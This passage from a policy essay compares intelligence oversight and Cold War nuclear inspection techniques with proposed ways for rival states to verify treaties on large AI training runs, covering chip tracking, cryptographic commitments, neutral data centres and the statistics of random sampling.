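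Government funding can also compromise the independence of a body that oversees the government. In May 2025 Lord Beamish, who chairs Britain's parliamentary intelligence committee, warned that it lacked the resources to keep working. He also objected that the committee's office belonged to the Cabinet Office, whose intelligence work the committee oversees.

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. He also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, which left it without enough members to conduct official business. An inspector general who has seen colleagues dismissed may hesitate to tell Congress that a favoured AI system breaks the rules.

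An overseer also needs the power to enforce its findings. Since 2024 CTIVD has had binding powers over hacking and automated data analysis in cyber investigations, according to another document on Officiële Bekendmakingen. It can also block extensions for some bulk data, subject to appeal. Much of its other work ends in recommendations. On the supporting use of bulk data, it advised the services to comply and suggested that the government consider a new legal basis, with safeguards, if the practice proved necessary. The government is now revising the intelligence law. Bits of Freedom fears that the revision will weaken oversight, and says the services want this. It also asks whether training AI is a good enough reason to process millions of people's private communications.

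Finally, overseers need truthful answers. MI5 gave false evidence to British courts in the case of an informant known as Agent X. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* records that IPCO carried out no inspections on the matter that year, while litigation continued. An overseer with direct access to systems, such as CTIVD, depends less on what officials choose to say.

### Why a rival would not be convinced

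Domestic overseers can examine secret material with almost no tradeoff between transparency and security, because the information stays within one state. Inspectors from CTIVD, the Dutch intelligence oversight body, can read files in the services' own systems and publish their conclusions without the details, and a Dutch court can punish them if they leak.

A foreign government sees only an overseer's conclusions and has to decide how far to believe them. Suppose a parliament and a rival state both think there is a 30 per cent chance that an agency is breaking a rule on AI, and that an agency obeying the rule always gets a clean report. The parliament trusts the overseer and thinks a guilty agency would get a clean report only 10 per cent of the time, so a clean report should lower its estimate to about 4 per cent. The rival thinks the overseer would protect its own country and that a guilty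 agency would get a clean report 95 per cent of the time, so its estimate should fall only to about 29 per cent, even if the overseer was honest and did excellent work.

An overseer that publishes embarrassing findings, as CTIVD did, should gain some credibility abroad. But CTIVD was enforcing Dutch law, mainly to protect people's privacy, and a rival would worry more about whether the Netherlands was secretly building a cyber weapon. Such a weapon might be legal under Dutch law, in which case CTIVD would have nothing to report. A committee that willingly exposes a privacy violation might also keep quiet about a weapon the country's defence depended on.

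Even friendly states find it hard to combine their oversight. In 2018 CTIVD and its counterparts in Belgium, Denmark, Norway and Switzerland warned of a gap in the oversight of data that their intelligence services exchange. Each body could follow the data only as far as its own border, and secrecy rules prevented them from discussing the details of their findings. Rival states would be able to share even less, so they would need evidence that did not depend on the other side's word, such as measurements by their own inspectors or by equipment that both sides trusted.

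## Nuclear inspections: checking objects the inspector may not see

The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other's word during the Cold War, but from 1988 their inspectors checked each other's missiles without learning how to build them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It ended in August 2019, when the United States completed its withdrawal, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty*.

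### Telling two missiles apart

The hardest missiles to tell apart came from the same factory, in the closed Soviet city of Votkinsk. The factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, whose range of 10,500 kilometres put it outside the treaty. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, they could be told apart by the number of stages, two in the SS-20 and three in the SS-25, and by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 20 centimetres longer in the SS-25.

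Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the factory gate and watched it day and night, but they had no right to enter the plant. They could weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and scan it with an X-ray machine called CargoScan to find the dimensions of the missile inside. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile at random and look inside its canister.

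Even eight openings a year were a useful deterrent, because the Soviets could not know in advance which canisters the inspectors would pick. If the factory shipped 80 missiles a year and 10 of them were disguised SS-20s, eight random openings would have about a two-in-three chance of exposing at least one SS-20.

An X-ray that shows a missile's length may also show how it works. The two countries' 1989 *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* addressed this risk by letting the inspected side reject equipment that could do things unconnected with the inspection. When the Americans declared the CargoScan X-ray machine ready in early 1990, Soviet officials still raised objections about how its magnetic tapes would be stored, how the two sides would operate it together and whether its X-rays were safe, according to the Federation of American Scientists.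 A former inspector recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that they also worried about which design details the machine might reveal.

In March 1990 three missiles left the factory without a scan, and the US secretary of state protested. The Soviets had opened the first missile's canister before it left, and inspectors with flashlights had counted three stages. Experts from both countries then agreed on changes to the equipment and procedures, and scanning began by the end of the month. The Soviets may have found opening the canister easier to accept because inspectors could only remember what they saw, whereas analysts could study a stored X-ray for years.

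Inspectors used a different method at bases that had switched from SS-20s to SS-25s. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the inspectors measured the fast neutrons coming through the canister wall to tell the two apart. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that they compared each reading with benchmarks from a special inspection in 1989. If the reading differed by more than 50 per cent, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random for opening, whatever the readings showed. These neutron measurements were the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the missiles, according to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

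Three similar warheads should emit roughly three times as many neutrons as one, so a 50 per cent tolerance was tight enough to tell the missiles apart. A more sensitive instrument would have revealed more. In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) used a portable gamma-ray detector to identify uranium-235 and plutonium-239 in a warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava*, but their measurements did not reveal the warhead's detailed design.

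### Why both sides must trust the same box

The INF inspectors only had to tell two known missiles apart. A treaty that limited stored warheads, or required states to dismantle them, would be harder to verify because an inspector would need to know that a sealed container held a real warhead. Measurements good enough to show this would be highly classified.

An information barrier is the conventional solution. It is a machine that takes the secret measurement, analyses it internally and turns on a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), describe two ways for it to decide:

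- It can check agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The warhead's owner then knows exactly how to cheat. If the minimum is 2 kilograms and the warhead contains 4, the owner can remove almost half the plutonium and still get a green light.
- It can compare the warhead with a template, a detailed fingerprint of a warhead already accepted as genuine. This is much harder to fool, but the machine has to handle far more secret data.

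In both cases the two countries must trust the same machine. The country that owns the warhead, known as the host, must be sure that the machine has no hidden memory or transmitter. The inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to pass a fake warhead, which the host could do because the machine will probably stay in its country between inspections. Taking the machine home after an inspection and dismantling it would reassure the inspector, but might reveal any secrets still inside. Even if the two countries build the machine together, the inspector must confirm at each visit that it is the one they built.

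### A measurement that reveals nothing

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) proposes a way to avoid recording the secret at all. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such proofs for mathematical statements in the 1980s.

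The physical version fires a beam of neutrons through the warhead. Detectors on the far side count the neutrons that get through, and the counts together form a rough image of what is inside. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. The bubbles add up over successive exposures, so the host can put bubbles in a tube before the inspection.

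In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), Glaser and colleagues set out the procedure, which a simplified version with two detector positions can illustrate:

1. The inspector picks a warhead from a deployed missile as the reference. The host offers a second warhead for testing, and both go into sealed containers.
2. The two sides agree on the count that a detector would show with nothing in the beam, say 1,000.
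3. The inspector chooses the angle of the containers and the positions of the detectors.
4. The host secretly prepares two identical sets of detectors. In each set, the left detector starts with 700 bubbles and the right one with 300, and opaque covers hide them.
5. The inspector decides at random which set to use on the reference and which on the tested warhead.
6. After both exposures, the two sides count the bubbles.

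| | Left detector | Right detector |
|---|---|---|
| Secret starting count | 700 | 300 |
| A genuine warhead adds | 300 | 700 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| A fake adds | 500 | 500 |
| **Total for the fake** | **1,200** | **800** |

A genuine warhead brings every detector's reading to 1,000. The inspector knew that number beforehand, so the inspector learns nothing about the design from the result. A fake produces different readings because the host prepared the detectors for a genuine warhead.

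The host could try to cheat by preparing one set of detectors for the fake, with 500 bubbles in each. Both detectors would read 1,000 if the inspector used that set on the fake, but 800 and 1,200 if the inspector used it on the reference. The host has a 50 per cent chance of going undetected once, and about a 3 per cent chance of doing so five times in a row with fresh detectors. In slides for a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95 per cent after five rounds. The inspector has to choose after the host has prepared the detectors, because a host who knew the choice in advance could match each set to its object.

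### Why the noise must be secret too

Neutrons arrive at random, so repeated measurements of the same object give slightly different counts. When the average is 1,000, the typical deviation is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. The fake's totals differ from 1,000 by about six times that much, which would almost never happen by chance.

The variation in the totals could also reveal the secret. If the host started the left detector with exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the 300 added by the warhead would vary, and the total would typically deviate by 17. The right detector's total would typically deviate by 26. An inspector who saw enough totals could use these deviations to learn about the warhead. The host must therefore let the starting counts vary at random too, as they do when the bubbles come from neutrons. Both totals then typically deviate by about 32, as they would with no warhead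 there.

Noise also limits what the inspector can detect. A better fake that added 310 and 690 would produce totals of 1,010 and 990, which look genuine. If the agreed count were raised to 100,000, the same fake would be off by 1,000, about three times the typical deviation, but the exposure would take 100 times as long with the same beam and detectors. Using more detectors also helps. Glaser and colleagues simulated a test object in which lead had replaced rings of tungsten. With the threshold set so that 5 per cent of genuine objects failed and needed retesting, readings from 60 to 65 detectors were enough to keep the chance of missing the fake below 1 per cent.

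### The experiment with metal cubes

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a small version built at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, arranged in a pattern under an aluminium hood, stood in for the warhead. Seven bubble detectors were lined up behind the cubes, each prepared to reach 1,191 bubbles over ten exposures. The researchers tested one object identical to the reference and four fakes.

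| Object | Chance of a deviation this large from a genuine object |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 47 per cent |
| Pattern reversed left to right | Less than 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10 quadrillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3 per cent |

The identical object showed only the variation expected from noise. The researchers easily caught three of the fakes, but the aluminium substitution was borderline. An inspector would have rejected it at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate but passed it at 1 per cent. Philippe and colleagues suggest that more counts or repeated tests would help.

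They also worked out the odds for a larger inspection. Suppose a host brings one genuine reference and nine fakes, with nine sets of detectors prepared for fakes and one for the real warhead. The inspector has a 1 in 10 chance of matching the genuine set to the reference, in which case everything passes. Otherwise there is a mismatch, and if the test misses 10 per cent of mismatches, the host escapes another 9 per cent of the time. The host's total chance of escaping is 19 per cent, which might already be low enough to deter cheating, and a second independent round would reduce it to less than 4 per cent.

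The experiment showed that the principle works, but it was far from a usable inspection. It used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Telling steel from aluminium is also easier than detecting, for example, that someone has replaced weapons-grade plutonium with a less useful grade.

### What Sandia's reviewers found

Sandia National Laboratories held a tabletop exercise on the method in September 2014. In a separate review, *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues praised the inspector's last-minute choice but found problems with the rest. The method proves only that the objects are alike, so they could all be empty containers. The inspector needs independent grounds to trust the reference object and has to keep track of it between inspections. Taking it from a deployed missile helps, since a state has little reason to put fakes on its own missiles.

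The reviewers also found that a failed test can reveal secrets about an honest host's warhead. If the neutron source broke down, the detectors would still show 700 and 300, and the inspector could subtract these from 1,000 to learn what the warhead would have added. A slightly misaligned container would reveal less, but small errors in the same direction could add up over many inspections. Shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles would hide which part of the warhead each reading came from. The reviewers thought this might solve the problem, though they weren't sure the remaining variation would reveal nothing.

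Repeating a test takes longer in a nuclear inspection than in cryptography, where a computer can run thousands of rounds. Marleau and colleagues estimated that each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours. That makes it difficult to reduce the risks of cheating and false alarms at the same time.

### Later tests

Researchers have since tried other ways to hide the measurement. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), the host places a filter of secret shape in line with the warhead's core, so that the inspector sees only their combined thickness. The researchers simulated a core and its filter using data from a five-minute measurement with nothing in the neutron beam.

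Some inspections avoid the problem by checking that an object is *not* nuclear. An ordinary crate has no nuclear design to protect, so the host can allow a more revealing measurement. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes a field exercise by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The exercise imagined a treaty requiring states to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites at certain military bases, and inspectors used radiation measurements to confirm that the items they found were not nuclear. Inspectors also used neutron detectors for this purpose under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026.

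Other proposals would track warheads with less physical access. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) combines cryptographic commitments with digital zero-knowledge proofs to let a state show that its secret records comply with a treaty's limits. Such proofs could expose inconsistent records, but someone would still have to check that the records matched the actual warheads.

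### How the inspections in Iraq failed

Unlike the inspectors at Votkinsk, who knew which gate to watch, inspectors in Iraq were searching for programmes that the government might have hidden anywhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to carry out many of the inspections.

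The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. When inspectors learned who moved hidden documents, by what routes and to which buildings, they also learned about his security. Scott Ritter, who had been on the first American team at Votkinsk, led some of UNSCOM's searches.

Iraq's fear that the inspections would help its enemies had some basis. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military and security communications. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied for anyone. The inspectors had their own reason to want intercepted messages, which might reveal an order to empty a building before they arrived. This made it hard to separate intelligence for the inspections from intelligence for overthrowing the government. In December 1998, just after the inspectors withdrew,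 the United States and Britain bombed Iraqi targets, including the regime's security forces.

Iraq was still not an honest prover, because it had hidden real weapons programmes from inspectors before suspending them. It also may not have wanted to prove its innocence to everyone. Marleau and colleagues recall that Saddam said he wanted his neighbours to believe he had nuclear weapons, but expected the CIA to work out that he didn't. Publicly passing an inspection would have satisfied Washington but weakened him against Iran.

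An information barrier would not have solved Iraq's problem, because it protects the design of an object that the host has agreed to present. Saddam needed to hide where he slept and who protected him, and an inspector could learn that by walking through a palace without any instruments.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest systems that states have widely used, including the INF Treaty's. Undiscovered violations wouldn't appear in this record, so it may make those systems look better than they were. Earlier inspections of civilian nuclear programmes concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons before the Gulf War despite these inspections.

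### What carries over to AI

Letting the inspector choose items at random, after the inspected party has committed to them, works just as well for AI. Suppose a military lab commits cryptographically to the records of all its computing jobs, and the verifier then picks 200 records at random and checks them inside a secure facility. If 2 per cent of the records were false, the sample would have about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one false record. The check would not reveal a job that the lab had never recorded.

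Comparing two models is easier than comparing two warheads. If their commitments match, the files are the same, with no neutron noise to allow for. A mismatch reveals nothing about what is in either file, whereas a failed neutron test can leak part of a warhead's design. But a commitment is less useful once a model changes. Two genuine warheads can pass as the same despite small manufacturing differences, while changing a single number in a model produces a completely different commitment. The inspector can't tell from the new commitment whether the lab made a trivial correction or taught the model to design weapons, and has to test the model again.

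Copying is a more serious problem. A warhead can be in only one place, moving it takes a vehicle, and building another requires scarce nuclear material. A lab can copy a model's weights onto drives or send them through a cable, leaving the original in place for the inspector. Watching a gate, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, would catch very little of this. The inspector would also struggle to find a model they could trust as a reference for checking others. An inspector could take a reference warhead from a deployed missile, and a model in a public service is at least answering real customers, but a secret military model has no comparable source.

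An AI inspector would also find it harder than a nuclear inspector to judge danger from measurements. The INF inspectors could count warheads by measuring the neutrons the warheads emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that AI has no comparable measurement that experts could check against objective standards, because methods for reading a model's internal workings are not mature enough to give conclusive evidence. Two models with different weights may be equally dangerous, so showing that a model differs from a banned one doesn't show that it is safe.

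The chips that train and run models are physical objects that inspectors can count. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checking how states use large numbers of these chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. They also accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. However, Baker's conclusion depends on methods for checking chips without exposing the data they process, and in 2023 those methods still needed research.

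## A treaty on large AI data centres that includes military ones

An AI treaty between rival states would probably start with chips, because the largest training runs need thousands of them for months at a time. For example, two rivals could agree on rules for any training run or deployment on that scale, whether by a company, an army or an intelligence agency. Each state would have to declare these runs and deployments to the other. The training data could not include instructions for making biological weapons, and the finished model would have to pass a test for weapons knowledge before wide use.

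Governments have discussed much more modest measures than a treaty on data centres. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system needs little verification, because each government decides what to report. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further and propose that a coalition led by the two countries restrict dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training until development can continue without catastrophic risks.

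### Four ways to cheat

A state could break the hypothetical treaty in four ways. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set inspectors a task for each:

- The state could submit false records of what a data centre did. Inspectors have to confirm that its models and their outputs really came from the data and code it declared.
- It could submit honest records of work that breaks the rules and hope that nobody notices. Inspectors have to test the declared models, data and code.
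- It could do extra work on the chips in a declared data centre. Inspectors have to account for nearly all the computing that takes place there.
- It could build a data centre and never declare it. Inspectors have to establish that no large hidden ones exist.

If inspectors succeed at all four tasks, the state can commit a large violation only by combining several small ones. But a state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If they would catch 95 per cent of false records but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, they would catch such a state only about 30 per cent of the time.

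The first two tasks are the hardest for an army to accept, because their records include the model's weights, training data and code. The third mainly requires inspectors to know how much computing took place, and the fourth requires them to know where the chips are. Baker and colleagues consider a list of data centres much less sensitive than records of their use. A rival could use the list to choose military targets but not to copy a model.

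Inspectors could guard against hidden data centres by following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, but companies have already sold millions of chips without such tracking. One estimate put Nvidia's 2024 shipments of one type, the H100, at 1.5 to 2 million. If inspectors lost track of half a per cent of 2 million chips, 10,000 would be missing, enough for a large training run. The missing chips might also be spread across many sites. Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to split a training run between many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

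The treaty would also miss a good deal of military AI. Baker and colleagues cover only work that uses thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. They acknowledge that a small model may be enough for a narrow military purpose. An army that bought a finished model and fine-tuned it on secret documents might need far fewer chips. In that case, it would have nothing to declare until it used the model on a large scale.

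### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six methods, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover all four tasks by itself, so a state that defeated one would still have to evade the rest.

| Layer | How it works | What an army or intelligence agency would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep signed records of the work they do | Chips that its rival has reason to trust |
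| Network taps | Devices record a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Jointly checked devices on wires that carry secrets |
| Sensors | Power meters and other instruments show how much computing took place, and separate machines repeat parts of the declared work | Instruments beside its chips, and secret data on machines that its rival helps to secure |
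| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward | Regular meetings between its staff and the inspectors |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees on agreed subjects | Staff with security clearances answering a rival's questions |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Nothing, since it needs no cooperation |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews are the simplest of these to set up, because they don't depend on new technology. Companies could accept them, and Illinois already requires large AI developers to have an internal reporting channel. For an intelligence agency, they may be the most demanding of the six, because they would put its staff in contact with foreign officials, which agencies work hard to prevent. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the questions to compliance and hiring interviewers from third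 countries. Even so, the interviewers would learn who works on the agency's models, which would be valuable information for a foreign spy service.

These methods would also work less well in a secret institution, because they depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a violation quiet. The published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a carefully chosen team of 20. AI that automates engineering work will make small teams more common.

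The technical layers involve fewer meetings but require more trust in equipment. Records made inside the chips show most clearly what the chips did, but the verifier must trust chips that a rival owns and may have designed or manufactured. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated leading chipmakers' security features, and manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after sale. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

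Network taps and sensors avoid some of this expense because technicians could add them to existing data centres. But they are less precise because they observe the chips from outside. If sensors could account for a data centre's work only to within 5 per cent, the operator of a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. The sensors would reveal little about a secret model. The machines that repeat parts of the work are more intrusive, since they need the actual data.

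### One secret training run

Harack and colleagues propose a way to check such data without showing it to the other side. Suppose an army wants to train a model with a trillion parameters (weights) on classified intelligence reports. Before training starts, inspectors from the rival state compare the data centre's hardware and wiring with an agreed plan. They leave behind cameras and other sensors that detect tampering without revealing what the chips are computing. The inspectors return at random times and whenever the army replaces parts.

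During training, the data centre produces a stream of cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that tie the army to the exact contents of a file without revealing them. They cover the training data, the code and the state of the model at each stage. The rival receives only the strings, while the army keeps the files. The strings could come from the chips' confidential-computing features or from network equipment that both sides have inspected. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat two independent systems.

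After the run, the rival chooses which parts to check. The army encrypts the files for those parts and sends them to a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, which both states have inspected and continue to monitor. Computers there open the files and check them against the commitments.

The rival's tests are then run on the model on the same machines, using a program that both sides have approved. The army cannot see the test questions, and the rival cannot see the model. Only the results leave the building, and the machines delete the army's files in a way that both sides can confirm.

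Harack and colleagues call the development of neutral data centres, or the discovery that they are infeasible, a major crux for AI verification. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves such a centre unless both states agree. Each state might keep the right to erase or destroy the machines if someone attacked the building, and having several centres in different countries would stop any one host from threatening to close the only one. The main technical obstacle in 2025 was security. Harack and colleagues knew of no robust public solution, and of no civilian AI data centre that experts believed could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces.

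The treaty could also give the verifier more control by requiring the army's data centre to lock the finished model with two keys, one held by each state. The army could then use the model only after its rival was satisfied. This would prevent violations rather than detect them afterwards, but a rival could delay a military system by claiming that a test was inconclusive. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because it feared that an American supplier might interfere with a model, so it is very unlikely to give China a key. An army would more readily accept a check after the event, especially after a long delay, but a violation could then go undetected for longer.

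Some results will be ambiguous, and the two states might want a person to look at the data, but a person can't delete what they have seen. Harack and colleagues consider letting human assessors examine selected data inside the neutral centre and send out a single yes or no. Afterwards the assessors might have to stay out of government and AI companies for some years or, in the extreme case, live and work in isolation, which Harack and colleagues regard as unworkable in most situations. Baker and colleagues discuss using AI auditors instead, which could devise new tests as they went along and have their memories erased at the end, though both states would first have to trust the auditing model.

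The scheme works only for rules that a computer can check using digital records. It also works less well for models that use outside tools, such as the internet, because information can then enter and leave in ways the records may not account for. A training run on a fixed set of documents avoids this problem, but an intelligence agency would presumably want the finished model to search live databases, which would be much harder to verify.

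### What 300 checks would find and reveal

The rival can check a random sample of the training run instead of all of it. Suppose the army has committed to a record of the run divided into 10,000 segments, each containing its share of the training data and the state of the model before and after. If 1 per cent of the segments break the rule, a random check has a 99 per cent chance of picking one that follows it. The chance that 300 random checks all miss the violations is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspection has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

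If each check releases one bit, a pass or a fail, the 300 checks release at most 300 bits by design. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, contains 8 trillion bits, so the rival receives far too little to copy it.

The calculation assumes that the tests are sound, that the commitments cover all the work and that nothing leaks by another route. It is less comforting when these assumptions fail:

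- If a test misses half of the violations it examines, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95 to 78 per cent.
- If a test wrongly fails one innocent segment in 1,000, an honest army has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks.
- If the army did the forbidden work on chips that produced no commitments, even 10,000 checks would find nothing.
- If signals from the machines reveal something about the data, the limit of 300 bits no longer holds.

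The chance of finding a violation also depends on how many there are. If only 10 of the 10,000 segments break the rule, 300 checks have about a 26 per cent chance of finding one, and the rival would need about 2,600 checks to get back to 95 per cent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a similar figure for traffic records. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however many records there are.

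Sampling therefore suits some rules better than others. An army that wanted to train a much larger model than it had declared would have to falsify a large part of its records, so a modest sample would probably expose it. Instructions for making a pathogen might fit in one segment, and 300 checks would have a 3 per cent chance of selecting it. Searching all of the training data would work better for that rule. It would take much less computing than repeating the training, and even 10,000 results would release only 10,000 bits. When a check involves repeating the work, the amount of computing becomes the limit, since 300 segments amount to 3 per cent of the original run and 2,600 to 26 per cent.

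Even a few bits can be damaging, since twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility among a million. If the rival could ask any question, it might use a few of its 300 checks to find out whether the training data mentioned a particular agent or submarine. The army has to prevent this without reading the secret questions. Baker and colleagues suggest that the approved program could restrict the tests, for example by letting them query the model but not read individual weights. The two states could also agree to release one verdict for the whole inspection. That would reduce 300 bits to one, but after a failure the rival would no longer know where to look. If the army is honest and the tests are good, every check returns the pass that the rival expected, much as a genuine warhead in the zero-knowledge test always gives the same neutron count.

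### Monitored hardware at a secret location

The scheme so far depends on the army telling its rival where its data centre is. An army may accept this for a large training site, which is hard to hide from satellites anyway, but would be more reluctant to reveal the location of the computers it relied on in a war.

Harack and colleagues suggest putting those computers in shipping containers. Both states would inspect a container in a shared facility, confirm which chips were inside and seal it. The army could then take it anywhere. Equipment in the container would keep sending encrypted proof that nobody had tampered with it, along with cryptographic commitments to the work the chips were doing. The messages would travel through the army's network, which would conceal where they came from. If they stopped for longer than an agreed time, the army would have to bring the container back for another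 inspection. The rival would know what the chips were and whether the army was using them within the rules, but not where they were.

A container with four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, for example, would hold 288 chips, so an army would need 35 such containers to have 10,000 chips. Each would be too small to count as a large data centre, but together they could support a large deployment.

Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative and identify three problems with it. The readings from a container's sensors might reveal its position, so the sensors would need shielding and deliberately limited precision. Technicians could not replace a broken chip in the field without breaking the seal, so the army would have to tolerate some failures or keep sending containers back. An army might also refuse to commit to every piece of data its wartime systems handled, in which case the two sides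 would have to settle for less detailed information. The need for constant messages also seems to be a problem, because a ship keeping radio silence could not send them.

The treaty could reduce these problems by confining training to large, known sites and allowing only finished models in the containers. The rival would then concentrate its most intrusive checks on those sites. Harack and colleagues argue that this might also make a surprise attack less tempting. The training sites would be vulnerable, but some of the hidden containers would probably survive, so the attacker could not expect to disarm the other side. The arrangement works only if training new models matters more to the balance of power than running existing ones. If an army could gain a decisive advantage by running more copies of a model it already had, the containers would need strict monitoring too.

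### What existed in 2026

Engineers have built parts of this system, mostly for customers who trust one another more than rival armies do. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, on a pilot that used confidential computing to run safety tests without exposing confidential material. Securing the system would be harder under the treaty, because the attacker might be the government that owned the chips.

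*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use, from deployable now to speculative, based on a review of published research. The most mature methods include the billing records of cloud companies, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software can also tell AI training from other work by its use of power, networks and chips, and did so with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs when nobody was trying to fool it. Ansari found no systematic test against an operator who disguises the work, and no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone.

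Cloud records cover only the provider's own machines, so they would be of little help with an army that owned its computers. A treaty would benefit more from chips that count their own operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that refuses forbidden work. Ansari finds that these are among the least mature of the 20. Space on the chip isn't the obstacle, since the circuits for one proposed counter would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. But chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. By then chip production may have spread to more companies and countries, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the features.

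Equipment outside the chips could arrive sooner. Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that a focused effort might produce it in as little as several months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which appeared about a year later, specifies one such device in detail, but no demonstration model existed yet. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build one in a few months with fairly cheap parts.

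The device would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would remove the parts of the traffic where someone could hide a message, then compute a commitment to the rest and send only that commitment to the verifier. The optical fibre carrying the commitments would pass through a splitter, a passive component that divides the light, so the prover could see everything the verifier received. The two sides would jointly generate any random numbers the device needed. The design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, an advantage nuclear inspectors never had with information barriers.

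The design's targets are to work in data centres with 100,000 chips or more and to handle millions of packets of data a second without much delay. That packet rate is roughly the traffic on one connection of 100 gigabits per second, a common size at the edge of a data centre. At full capacity, such a connection carries about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) a day, and the prover would have to keep the data for as long as the treaty allowed the verifier to ask for it.

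The design assumes a data centre with heavy, continuous traffic from answering paying customers' questions. A military training site should need to send out much less, which could make it easier to watch. However, the device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, and it doesn't directly prevent the work. A complete model of 8 trillion bits would be hard to smuggle past it, but a hidden model's answer to a single question might be only a few thousand characters long. The design also leaves several problems to others, including how to find undeclared data centres, monitor the building and repeat a computation exactly enough to confirm what it was.

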